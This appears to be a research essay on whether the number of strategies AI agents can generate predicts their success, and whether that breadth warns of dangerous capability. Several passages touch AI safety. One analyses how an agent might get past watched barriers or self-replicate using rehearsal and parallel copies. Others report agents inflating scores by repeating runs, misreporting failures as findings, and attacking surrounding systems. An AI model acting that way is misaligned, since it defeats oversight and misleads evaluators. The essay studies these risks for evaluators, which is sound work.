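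Changing the agent while keeping the same model gives better evidence. Qian and colleagues had developed EscapeAgent, an addition that keeps a list of unsolved tasks and suggests uses for each new tool. Park and colleagues tried it with four models, and in every case it increased the number of solutions but lowered the originality score. An agent can evidently find more solutions without taking more original actions, for example by exploring more of its surroundings.

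The originality scores are also less reliable than the count of solutions, which comes from the game software. On 296 actions, the judge's originality ratings correlated at only 0.41 with those of human annotators, compared with 0.62 for elaboration and 0.64 for groundedness. The judge also rates only actions that do not immediately succeed, so a model gets no originality credit for ideas that work right away.

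An agent can also take different actions while following the same strategy. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) shows eight successful runs of a household task in which the agent finds a spray bottle and puts it in a cabinet. Seven runs used the same six actions, and the eighth differed only in one of the places where the agent looked. A new training method produced more varied routes, but these also differed in where the agent searched, so someone counting mechanisms would probably still count one.

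### Two recurring failures

Park and colleagues saw two failures in every model. In the first, an agent changes tools but keeps the same mechanism, much as Maier's participants sometimes offered a modified version of their first solution. In a laundry game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to get into a basement through a rusty gate or some other way. It had already loosened the gate with detergent and could not use that solution again. It tried a metal pipe, a dolly and a coin on the gate, then considered putting detergent on the pipe. A different solution was to move one of the washing machines with the dolly, but Claude did not find it in any of its four attempts.

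In the second failure, an agent makes a suitable tool but uses it on the most visible target. Some solutions require the agent to act on something other than the obstacle. For instance, one way to deal with a leaking pipe is to open a manhole with a lever so that the water drains away. An agent would fail in this way if it made a good lever but used it on the pipe.

GPT-5.4 similarly misused a clue in a burglary game. It took a number from a sticky note and entered three versions of it into a fingerprint safe, though the clue was for another object.

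The researchers partly blame the agents' records, which list recent steps in order but do not show which object the agent keeps failing with.

### Listing options before choosing

The proposed remedy, ReDNA, which led an agent to choose smoke over a hose, groups failed actions by object. The record for the beehive, for example, might list pest liquid, a call to 911, and a stick with a plastic bag as failures. After a set number of failures with one object, the model has to propose two to four different mechanisms before picking one.

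ReDNA found the most solutions on all four models tested:

| Model | Standard agent | EscapeAgent | ReDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 37 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 23 | 29 |

It also needed fewer steps per attempt than EscapeAgent, so its advantage did not come from longer searches. In the beehive scenario, GPT-5.4 went from one solution to all four. Simply telling agents to check that each action was feasible gave mixed results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 30 solutions to 25.

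Some gains were smaller when the researchers added randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by 11 percentage points instead of 20, and ReDNA's lead over EscapeAgent on GPT-5.4 was under 4 points.

Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to hiding the goal while the model lists its options. However, their published prompt puts both stages in a single request, with the goal below the instructions for the first stage, so the model can read the goal before it lists anything. The gain might instead come from asking for several different mechanisms, or from the record of failures. On GPT-5.4, the record alone raised the count from 27 to 33, about half of the total improvement.

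The researchers did use separate requests when they tried the method on the Alternate Uses Task. GPT-5.4's originality score rose from 2.91 to 3.77 out of 5, and its elaboration score rose from 4.36 to 4.97. These scores measure the quality of the uses, not how many different ones the model gave.

Asking an agent for one strategy may not be enough. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) found that having an agent state a strategy before each action made little difference by itself during training. The full method, which also encourages varied strategies and has the agent reflect on failed ones, gave better results.

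### Limits of the benchmark

The test has only ten scenarios, all written by the same researchers. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is only three solutions, each worth 1.8 percentage points. The catalogue also limits the maximum score to 55 solutions. In a game about a broken-down van, for example, it lists just three ways to get the tyre working.

The agents could see only their last ten steps, but attempts averaged 25 to 36 steps, so by the end an agent had lost most of what it had learned about its surroundings. Letting agents see more steps might raise their scores, but Wan and colleagues' results suggest it could also make them repeat themselves more.

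Developers have since released much stronger models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 among the releases of July 2026. Models have also improved quickly on some other puzzles. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles it attempted in each of three sets in April 2026. By October, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost always solved a different version of one of these puzzle types, a Sudoku variant. MUTATE's percentages therefore probably understate what current models can do.

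## Do more ideas lead to more success once they are carried out?

More ideas lead to more success when an agent can try them easily and tell which ones worked. The agents in MUTATE found more solutions when they had to list several mechanisms before acting, but a failed action in those games used up little more than a step. Failed attempts also do little harm in programming, where models have solved more problems when they varied their plans. In research and laboratory work, where an attempt can take weeks, promising plans have often led to disappointing results.

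### Varying the plan before writing code

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, suspected that models fail at hard programming problems because they keep writing slight variations of the same wrong program. Their method, PlanSearch, makes a model vary its plan first:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a few observations about it, usually three to six.
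2. The software forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one.
3. The model derives further observations from each combination, and the software combines these in the same way.
4. The model turns each resulting set of observations into a plan in plain language. It then supposes that the plan is wrong, criticises it and writes another.
5. The model turns each plan into an outline of a program, and then into the program itself.

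From n observations, the software can form 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 combinations. Four observations each time would give 11 × 11 = 121 sets of observations and 242 plans. In practice, PlanSearch usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations may be false, but they still push the model towards different plans.

The researchers compared PlanSearch with two simpler methods. In repeated sampling, the model writes a program directly, over and over. In IdeaSearch, it writes a plan before each program but does not combine observations. They scored each method by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. If a model has written n programs and c of them are correct, the estimate is

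pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With one correct program out of ten, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 50%.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. The researchers used only problems from May 2024 onwards, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ended in April.

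| Model | One try | 200 tries, repeated sampling | 200 tries, IdeaSearch | 200 tries, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

With 200 tries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's solve rate was 21 percentage points higher using PlanSearch than using repeated sampling. PlanSearch needs more compute per program, but it also did best when every method had the same amount of compute, as long as that amount was large enough.

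The exception is o1-mini, which gained only half a percentage point. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, so it may already have been considering several plans. Today's leading models also reason before they answer, so they may gain less from PlanSearch than the other models did in 2024.

With only one try, PlanSearch often did worse than asking for a program directly, most notably with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that spreads its attempts over many plans will pick any particular plan less often, including the right one. On one benchmark, PlanSearch had no clear advantage until the model had at least four tries.

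A rough check can greatly reduce the number of submissions needed. Each problem comes with a few public tests, and the researchers used them to discard faulty programs before submitting any. With this filter, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with PlanSearch solved 77.1% of the problems within 20 submissions, about as many as it had solved within 200 without the filter. The model still had to write hundreds of programs, so the filter did not reduce the number of ideas it needed.

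### Good plans and bad plans

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five plans for each of 75 problems that it could solve only some of the time, then write 25 programs from each plan. Most plans had success rates near 0% or 100%, so the model gained little from retrying a bad plan and had a better chance with a new one.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a share q of a model's plans could work, and each attempt to carry out a workable plan succeeds with probability e. If the model makes N attempts, divided equally among m plans, its chance of at least one success is

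P = 1 − [1 − q(1 − (1 − e)^(N/m))]^m.

Suppose one plan in five is workable and there are twelve attempts. If a workable plan is easy to carry out (e = 0.9), making all twelve attempts at one plan succeeds 20% of the time, while trying twelve plans once each succeeds 91% of the time. If it is hard (e = 0.1), the figures are 14% and 22%, so extra plans still help, but much less. The formula also leaves out practice. Someone learning a difficult technique gets better with each attempt, and might do worse by switching to a new one every time.

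### How the researchers measured diversity

To measure how much a method's programs differed, the researchers took up to 40 of them for each problem. GPT-4o mini described each program in plain language and then judged, for every pair, whether the two used a similar idea. The diversity score is

D = 1 − (number of similar pairs) / (number of pairs).

D is 0 if all the programs use the same idea and 1 if each uses a different one. For the twelve answers to the pipe puzzle, D would be 0.79 when they are compared by mechanism.

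Models and methods with higher diversity scores gained more from having 200 tries instead of one on all three benchmarks tested. Training can affect this gain. A version of DeepSeek-Coder trained only to continue text solved fewer problems than its instruction-tuned counterpart on the first try, but more when both had many tries.

Like semantic entropy, however, the score depends on how evenly the answers are spread across ideas, so it does not measure the number of distinct ideas. Forty programs split equally between two ideas score 0.51, but forty programs with ten ideas score only 0.40 if 31 share one idea and the other nine each have their own. The result therefore supports a link between varied attempts and success, but it does not show that the number of distinct ideas predicts success.

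The link may also look stronger than it is, because the researchers measured the gain relative to success on the first try. Rising from 40% to 60% counts as a 50% gain, while rising from 30% to 60% counts as a 100% gain. Varied plans tend to lower first-try success, which would inflate the gain. This cannot explain the whole effect, since PlanSearch also had the highest final success rates.

### Research ideas before and after the work

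A computer can test a program in seconds, but testing a research idea can take months. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about how to prompt language models. They randomly assigned 19 of them an idea from a human expert and the other 24 an idea from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without revealing the source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source, rated the projects. In an earlier study, other experts had rated the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

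The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Experts' ideas before | Experts' ideas after | Model's ideas before | Model's ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas started with significantly higher ratings than the experts' on all four measures, but their ratings fell significantly more once the ideas were carried out. Harsher reviewing cannot explain the larger drop, because the experts' ideas kept nearly the same ratings for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The model's ideas ended up rated slightly below the experts', but with only 43 projects, the difference was not statistically significant.

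Some of the model's ideas were impractical. One idea was to have native speakers of several languages judge a system's answers. A reviewer of the original idea had called this a possible major contribution, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of human judgment. Researchers dropped human evaluation in this way from six of the model's ideas and none of the experts' ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas.

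A more important reason is that the first reviewers often had to assume that a method would work. The second group could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak experiments. For most measures, an idea's first and second ratings were only weakly correlated.

This study tested the quality of ideas, not their number, but it matters for breadth because someone with a long list of ideas has to choose among them. The model's ideas came from the 2024 project that had 200 left after removing duplicates, and nobody could spend 103 hours on each.

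Suppose the true quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, and ratings made before the ideas are tried correlate with it at r. The top-rated idea out of ten will average 1.54r standard deviations above the mean, and the top-rated idea out of thirty will average 2.04r. Going from ten ideas to thirty therefore adds half a standard deviation if the ratings are perfect, but only a tenth if r is 0.2. When there is time to try only one idea, a longer list helps little if people cannot tell which ideas are good.

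### Written plans and laboratory work

Studies in biology show a similar contrast between plans and results. They compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet, though they did not count ideas. The UK AI Security Institute found that access to a model multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

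The physical trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices to use either models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no human guidance on the five tasks. They could repeat a task as often as they liked, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

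Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The most commonly completed core task was growing cells, which 69% of people with models and 55% of those without completed, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further. Their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

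The computer study and the laboratory trial differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Both used leading models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models' strength does not explain the difference. A written protocol can earn full marks without anyone carrying it out. In the laboratory, people also had to handle equipment, keep cells alive and notice when something looked wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

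Novices may also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong answers on one of the technical tasks, so people with models asked for materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using models, so the novices had access to better answers than the ones they ended up with.

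A large improvement in planning can also produce only a small improvement in results. Suppose 30% of people with only the internet would write a feasible plan. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises this to 67%. If only one feasible plan in ten leads to success in the laboratory, the success rates are 3% and 6.7%. A trial the size of this one would then have about two successes in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

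The trial cannot rule out a useful effect, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Findings also differ on whether using a model more helps. The AI Security Institute reports that novices who consulted a model more during laboratory experiments were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Neither result shows cause and effect, because determined people may both ask more questions and persist until they succeed.

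### Agents that rely on their first attempt

Agents can now carry out many research tasks themselves, so a person's lack of skill no longer limits the result. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which gave them little reason to try something different when they had the chance.

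The findings do not establish that more ideas would have helped. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests, in which models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that a second idea would not have fixed. It ran an experiment with such a tight limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

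*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch AI test, which gave agents plenty of room to experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Claude Fable 5 made essentially no progress.

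Extra attempts can raise an agent's score without bringing it any closer to its goal. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. An agent that tests a useless change ten times and reports the best result will overstate the change's value by about 1.5 standard deviations of the random variation. Both agents' transcripts include the observation that the repeats would inflate their scores.

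Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks.

### When breadth pays

These studies differ in many ways, but four conditions explain much of the pattern.

An agent that can make only three attempts will use at most three strategies from a list of thirty. A model can write 200 programs for one problem, whereas each project in the study of research ideas took over 100 hours. Participants in the laboratory trial could retry as often as they liked, but growing cells takes days, so eight weeks allowed few attempts.

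Having more ideas helps more when the agent can reliably check which ones succeed. Suppose one of ten programs is correct. With a good test, the agent finds it every time, but without one, it must pick a program at random and succeeds 10% of the time. PlanSearch had tests that could identify a correct program. The agents that repeated their training runs had a score that varied by chance, and they exploited that variation.

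**Failures that do not end the attempt.** A faulty program leaves the problem unchanged, so the next one has just as good a chance. Suppose instead that each strategy works with probability p, and that each failure ends the attempt with probability d. Someone who tries up to m strategies succeeds with probability

P = p(1 − sᵐ) / (1 − s), where s = (1 − p)(1 − d).

The table shows the result when each strategy has a 10% chance of working.

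| Chance that a failure ends the attempt | 1 strategy | 3 strategies | 10 strategies | 30 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 10% | 22% | 34% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When failures are harmless, going from ten strategies to thirty raises the chance of success from 65% to 96%. When one failure in five ends the attempt, the twenty extra strategies add only 2 percentage points, because the agent rarely gets far enough down its list to try them.

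**Skill in choosing.** The order in which an agent tries its strategies matters more when a failure can end the attempt. Suppose exactly one of ten strategies works, and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attempt. An agent that tries them in random order succeeds 20% of the time. If it can always narrow the list to three that include the working one, it succeeds 58% of the time. Adding ten more strategies that don't work would cut the 20% to 10%, so a longer list can lower the success rate. PlanSearch had the same problem when the model had only one try.

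The table also assumes that strategies fail independently. If ten strategies share a weakness, one obstacle can make them all fail. For example, a drain in the pipe would prevent every plan to float the ball out from working. Counting mechanisms instead of wordings removes some of this overlap, but different mechanisms can still depend on the same tool or false belief about the problem.

### A constraint that someone may be watching

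An agent facing a real constraint would have some of these advantages. If the barrier is in software, the agent can usually try again with little effort. It can often see whether it got through, although it may not know whether anyone noticed. It is harder to judge how well the agent would choose among its ideas. The models in Epoch's tests judged their own work poorly, but a barrier that visibly opens or stays shut gives clearer feedback than a research report.

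The main difference is that a failed attempt may hurt the agent's later chances. If someone is watching, a failure can end the agent's access or lead the defender to strengthen the barrier, which makes the remaining strategies less likely to work. One of the lower rows of the table would then apply, where the first few choices matter much more than the number of strategies on the list.

This gets worse for the agent when it has to pass several barriers in a row. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a system copying itself in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. In its tests from the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages but struggled with the later ones. Suppose there are four stages, and the agent has ten strategies per stage, each with a 10% chance of working. It gets through all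 four stages 18% of the time if failures are harmless, but only 1.4% of the time if one failure in five ends the attempt.

Rehearsal is one of two things that could restore the value of a long list. A player with a replica of the escape room at home can try every door there, then use the one that opens in the real room. This check is reliable only if the replica closely matches the real room.

Many copies of a model can also run at once, and ending one copy's attempt does not necessarily stop the others. If a hundred copies each try one strategy, the group may get a hundred attempts before a defender responds. The important measure is then how much the copies' first choices differ. When GPT-5.6 Sol suggested fitness products in separate sessions, nearly all the sessions began with a similar kind of idea. A hundred copies that behaved like that would mostly try the same kind of strategy, even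 if each could have listed many.

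## Is breadth a useful warning sign of dangerous capability?

Nobody has yet shown that the number of strategies a model can list is a useful warning sign of danger. A warning sign is a measurement that prompts evaluators to look more closely at a model, or to strengthen safeguards, while there is still time. A good one rises before the danger does, predicts whether the model can carry out its strategies, and improves on predictions from general capability alone. It is also hard to game and takes fewer resources than testing execution directly. Breadth shows some promise on timing and resources, but there is little evidence that it meets the other requirements.

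### How breadth measures up

Developers need time to respond to a warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the company's next full assessment. Breadth might also give early warning, because a model can often describe a plan before anyone can carry it out. For example, the UK AI Security Institute first saw models write feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, but the trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant benefit to novices doing the physical work.

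Breadth does not always rise as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas for fitness products covered fewer than half as many categories as those of GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model. The number of strategies a model can list may also rise too early to be a useful warning. If a puzzle has twelve valid strategies and models can list all twelve two years before they can carry any of them out, the count will stay at twelve for those two years and won't show that models are getting closer to carrying one out.

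There is little evidence that breadth predicts execution. The PlanSearch experiments did not count distinct ideas, and the MUTATE games count only solutions that an agent completes. Nobody appears to have measured breadth and execution separately, on the same tasks, across many models.

Even a strong correlation might reflect only general capability. Suppose general capability correlates at 0.75 with breadth and at 0.8 with execution, and breadth correlates at 0.6 with execution. By the formula that Schapiro and colleagues used, the specificity of breadth is then

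(0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) / √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.

An evaluator who already had the models' exam scores would learn nothing more about execution from the count.

Breadth is also easy to inflate or understate, because the count depends on the prompt and a model can refuse or hold back. Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a metric with the quality it stands for, and cite Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a developer could release only models that listed fewer than 20 strategies, it could train them to stop at 19 without making them safer. A model can also fail an execution test on purpose, but it cannot easily fake success when the environment checks the result.

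Listing strategies takes very little effort, although somebody still has to group them and decide which would work. Counting them saves the most time where testing execution is slow. For example, the 153 participants in the eight-week laboratory trial had access to almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. However, long lists help least when the work is slow. Variety helps more in programming, but there an evaluator can simply run the programs, so counting strategies saves little time.

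### Many weak strategies or a few strong ones

A count also ignores how good the strategies are. If a model lists n strategies that succeed or fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares two imaginary models. It assumes that someone can try every strategy on the list, which may not be possible if a failure alerts the defender.

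| | Breadth | Chance that each strategy works | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 1% | 33% |
| Model B | 4 | 20% | 59% |
| Model A, after a safeguard stops 35 of its strategies | 5 | 1% | 5% |

Model A has ten times the breadth of Model B but is less likely to have a strategy that works. It would need 89 strategies to match Model B's chance of success. After the new safeguard, Model A still has one more strategy than Model B, but its chance of success has dropped to 5%. Model B's chance is still 59% if the safeguard stops none of its four strategies, and zero if it stops them all.

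Strategies often fail for the same reason, which makes a long list less valuable. Suppose every strategy from both models fails when a guard is watching, and the guard looks away a quarter of the time. If each strategy's overall chance of working stays the same, Model A's chance of at least one success falls from 33% to 20%, and Model B's from 59% to 25%.

An evaluator who doesn't know how the strategies depend on each other can only set limits on the chance that at least one works. That chance is at least the chance that the best single strategy works, and at most the sum of the separate chances. The range is 1% to 40% for Model A and 20% to 80% for Model B.

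### Weighting the count

Adding up the chances of success gives a better measure than counting the strategies. For strategy i, let fᵢ be the chance that it would work if no safeguard stopped it, and sᵢ the chance that it would get past the safeguards in place. The weighted count is

W = Σᵢ fᵢsᵢ.

W is the average number of strategies that would succeed if someone tried them all. It is 0.4 for Model A, 0.8 for Model B, and 0.05 for Model A after the safeguard, so ranking the three cases by W gives the right order.

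The pipe puzzle shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose someone drills a drain at the bottom of the pipe to keep the ball in, which rules out floating but might make suction work. The chances in this table are made up, and each already combines feasibility with the effect of the drain.

| Mechanism | Without a drain | With a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Floating | 90% | 0% |
| Lifting with a lace | 10% | 10% |
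| Air jet | 5% | 5% |
| Suction | 0% | 20% |
| Sticking (no gum available) | 0% | 0% |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted count | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Chance that at least one works | 91% | 32% |

Breadth is three in both cases, although the drain cuts the chance of losing the ball by almost two-thirds. Evaluators also have to re-estimate the weights whenever a safeguard changes, because someone who only crossed out floating would miss the new strategy that the drain made possible.

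The weighted count, W, can still rank models wrongly. Ten independent strategies with a 10% chance of success each give a W of 1.0, while a single strategy with a 90% chance gives 0.9. Yet the model with ten strategies has only a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with 90% for the model with one. Evaluators should therefore report this chance alongside W and state what they assumed about independence.

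Finding realistic weights is the hard part. To estimate feasibility, the UK AI Security Institute scores written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Researchers then tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to validate the scores. Evaluators running a breadth test could similarly rate every strategy, carry out a random sample from each rating level, and use the success rates as weights.

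Ratings without such checks would be unreliable, since ratings of research ideas before and after the work was done were only weakly correlated. Small errors in the estimates also add up over a long list. The chance that at least one of Model A's forty strategies succeeds is 33% if the estimate for each is right, 13% if the true chance for each is a third of the estimate, and 70% if it is three times the estimate.

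Developers may already have some information about the effect of safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company writes a report that matches each identified way for severe harm to occur with the safeguards against it, and describes how effective they are. But every extra test needed to estimate the weights adds work to the weighted count, until it becomes simpler to test execution directly.

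### What developers and evaluators measure now

The main frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to manage severe risks set thresholds by what a model can do or help people do. None uses the number of strategies a model can list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not name the tests that will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The company says it cannot yet specify them in detail. The table shows one threshold from each framework, all on automating AI research.

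| Developer | Framework date | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated research |

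The wording closest to breadth is in OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, which a model can meet if it can "devise and execute" novel strategies from start to finish. The threshold does not specify how many strategies, and a model that can only devise them does not meet it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework that contains this threshold. The existing threshold still applied on September 1, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model had reached it, based on benchmark results and expert-led tests.

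Thresholds for losing control of a model also depend on ability. Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, has a tier for models that can reliably escape detection by a variety of evaluation methods. A model might evade those methods with one strategy or many.

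Other companies take a similar approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve developers and reports that most of their policies describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute reports models' success rates and the length of the tasks they can complete. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from 9% in late 2023 to 50% two years later. In May 2026 the institute was still reporting task length, along with whether models could complete long simulations from start to finish.

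Success at tasks is only indirect evidence of danger. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a perfect score on its test of self-replication skills would not necessarily mean that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try. A list of strategies is even weaker evidence, because the model has not carried out any of them.

Breadth could still serve as a quick first test. OpenAI runs automated tests that measure stand-ins for a dangerous capability, and can check the results with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or assessments by outside experts. A breadth test could be added to the automated tests if deep dives showed that its results closely tracked the capability.

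OpenAI notes that certain evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, even though passing them does not show that it has. Breadth scores cannot currently be used this way, because a model with a low score may still be dangerous if it has one good strategy. A high score does not establish that a model is dangerous either.

Developers have reason to look for new measures. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that such conclusions were becoming harder to reach with confidence and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

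### Finding gaps and comparing versions

The best use of a model's strategies is to check a defender's own list of threats for gaps. Developers already make such lists. Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. OpenAI identifies plausible ways for harm to occur, then chooses safeguards against each and decides how to measure whether they work. Developers may not test for or guard against a threat that is missing from their list.

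Suppose the designer of an escape room writes down twelve ways out. Several models together then list fifteen valid ways, nine of which the designer already had. The designer can test the other six in the room and block any that would spoil the game. The models' list is useful for this even if the number of strategies predicts nothing. This works best if the designer finishes the first list before seeing the models' suggestions, because seeing them earlier might narrow the designer's own search.

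The comparison can't prove that the combined list is complete. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 12 × 15 / 9 = 20 ways out. Together, the designer and the models have found 18, so about two are missing, and probably more, since people and models may overlook the same ones.

Evaluators could also track how breadth changes between versions of a model. Google DeepMind already checks a new version for meaningful new capabilities when deciding whether it needs another full assessment. A jump in breadth could be one more reason to test whether the model can carry out the strategies it generates.

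A fair comparison needs the same tasks, prompts and number of answers for both versions. If the evaluators change the scoring method, they need to rescore the old version's answers. They also need to run each version several times. If breadth on a task varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3, and each version gets ten runs, a difference of less than about 2.6 between the averages could easily be due to chance.

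Knowing which strategies a model generates may be more useful than knowing how many. If the old version of a model listed ten strategies and the new version lists ten different ones, breadth is unchanged, but the defender has ten more strategies to check.

### False reassurance, false alarms and published lists

A low count can reassure people when it shouldn't. The model may have refused, held back or had too few chances to answer. Even if the count is accurate, the model can still be dangerous if one of its strategies is likely to work. An evaluator who treated fewer than ten strategies as safe would approve Model B, which has a 59% chance of success, and stop Model A, which has a 33% chance.

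A high count of strategies can cause a false alarm, because many of them may be useless and the model may have no tendency to use them. A more capable model can also be less inclined to use such strategies. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did.

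False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when few models are dangerous. Suppose that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and a breadth test flags 4 of them along with 19 of the 95 safe ones. Only 4 of the 23 alarms, or 17%, are correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a quick follow-up test, but not if it delays a release for months. Evaluators may also start to ignore a test whose alarms are usually wrong.

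Publishing the lists could cause harm. It lets other researchers check how the scorers grouped the answers, which is fine for harmless puzzles, but a list of ways around a real safeguard could give attackers ideas before the defender had dealt with every strategy on it. Published lists may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then repeat the strategies without having to generate them.

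Some existing practices could guide the handling of such lists. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse. Anthropic may remove information from its public risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm, but it discloses the removal and aims to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers who examine a report see nearly all of it and comment publicly on whether the omissions were justified.

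Evaluators of a real safeguard could similarly give the full list only to the people who maintain it and to an independent reviewer who checks the scoring. The public version could describe the method and its limits. Even the count may be worth withholding while the safeguard has known weaknesses, because attackers could use a high number to choose a target. It also makes sense to generate the list only when someone is ready to act on it, since otherwise it could leak without making anything safer.

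### A study that could decide the matter

Researchers could test whether breadth predicts execution by measuring both on the same harmless tasks. Simulated escape rooms would work well if they were new, kept private until the study ended, and escapable through several different mechanisms. The software would have to simulate how objects behave instead of checking actions against a list of approved solutions, so that unforeseen strategies could succeed. The rooms would also vary in whether a failure could end the attempt, because breadth should matter more when an agent can keep trying.

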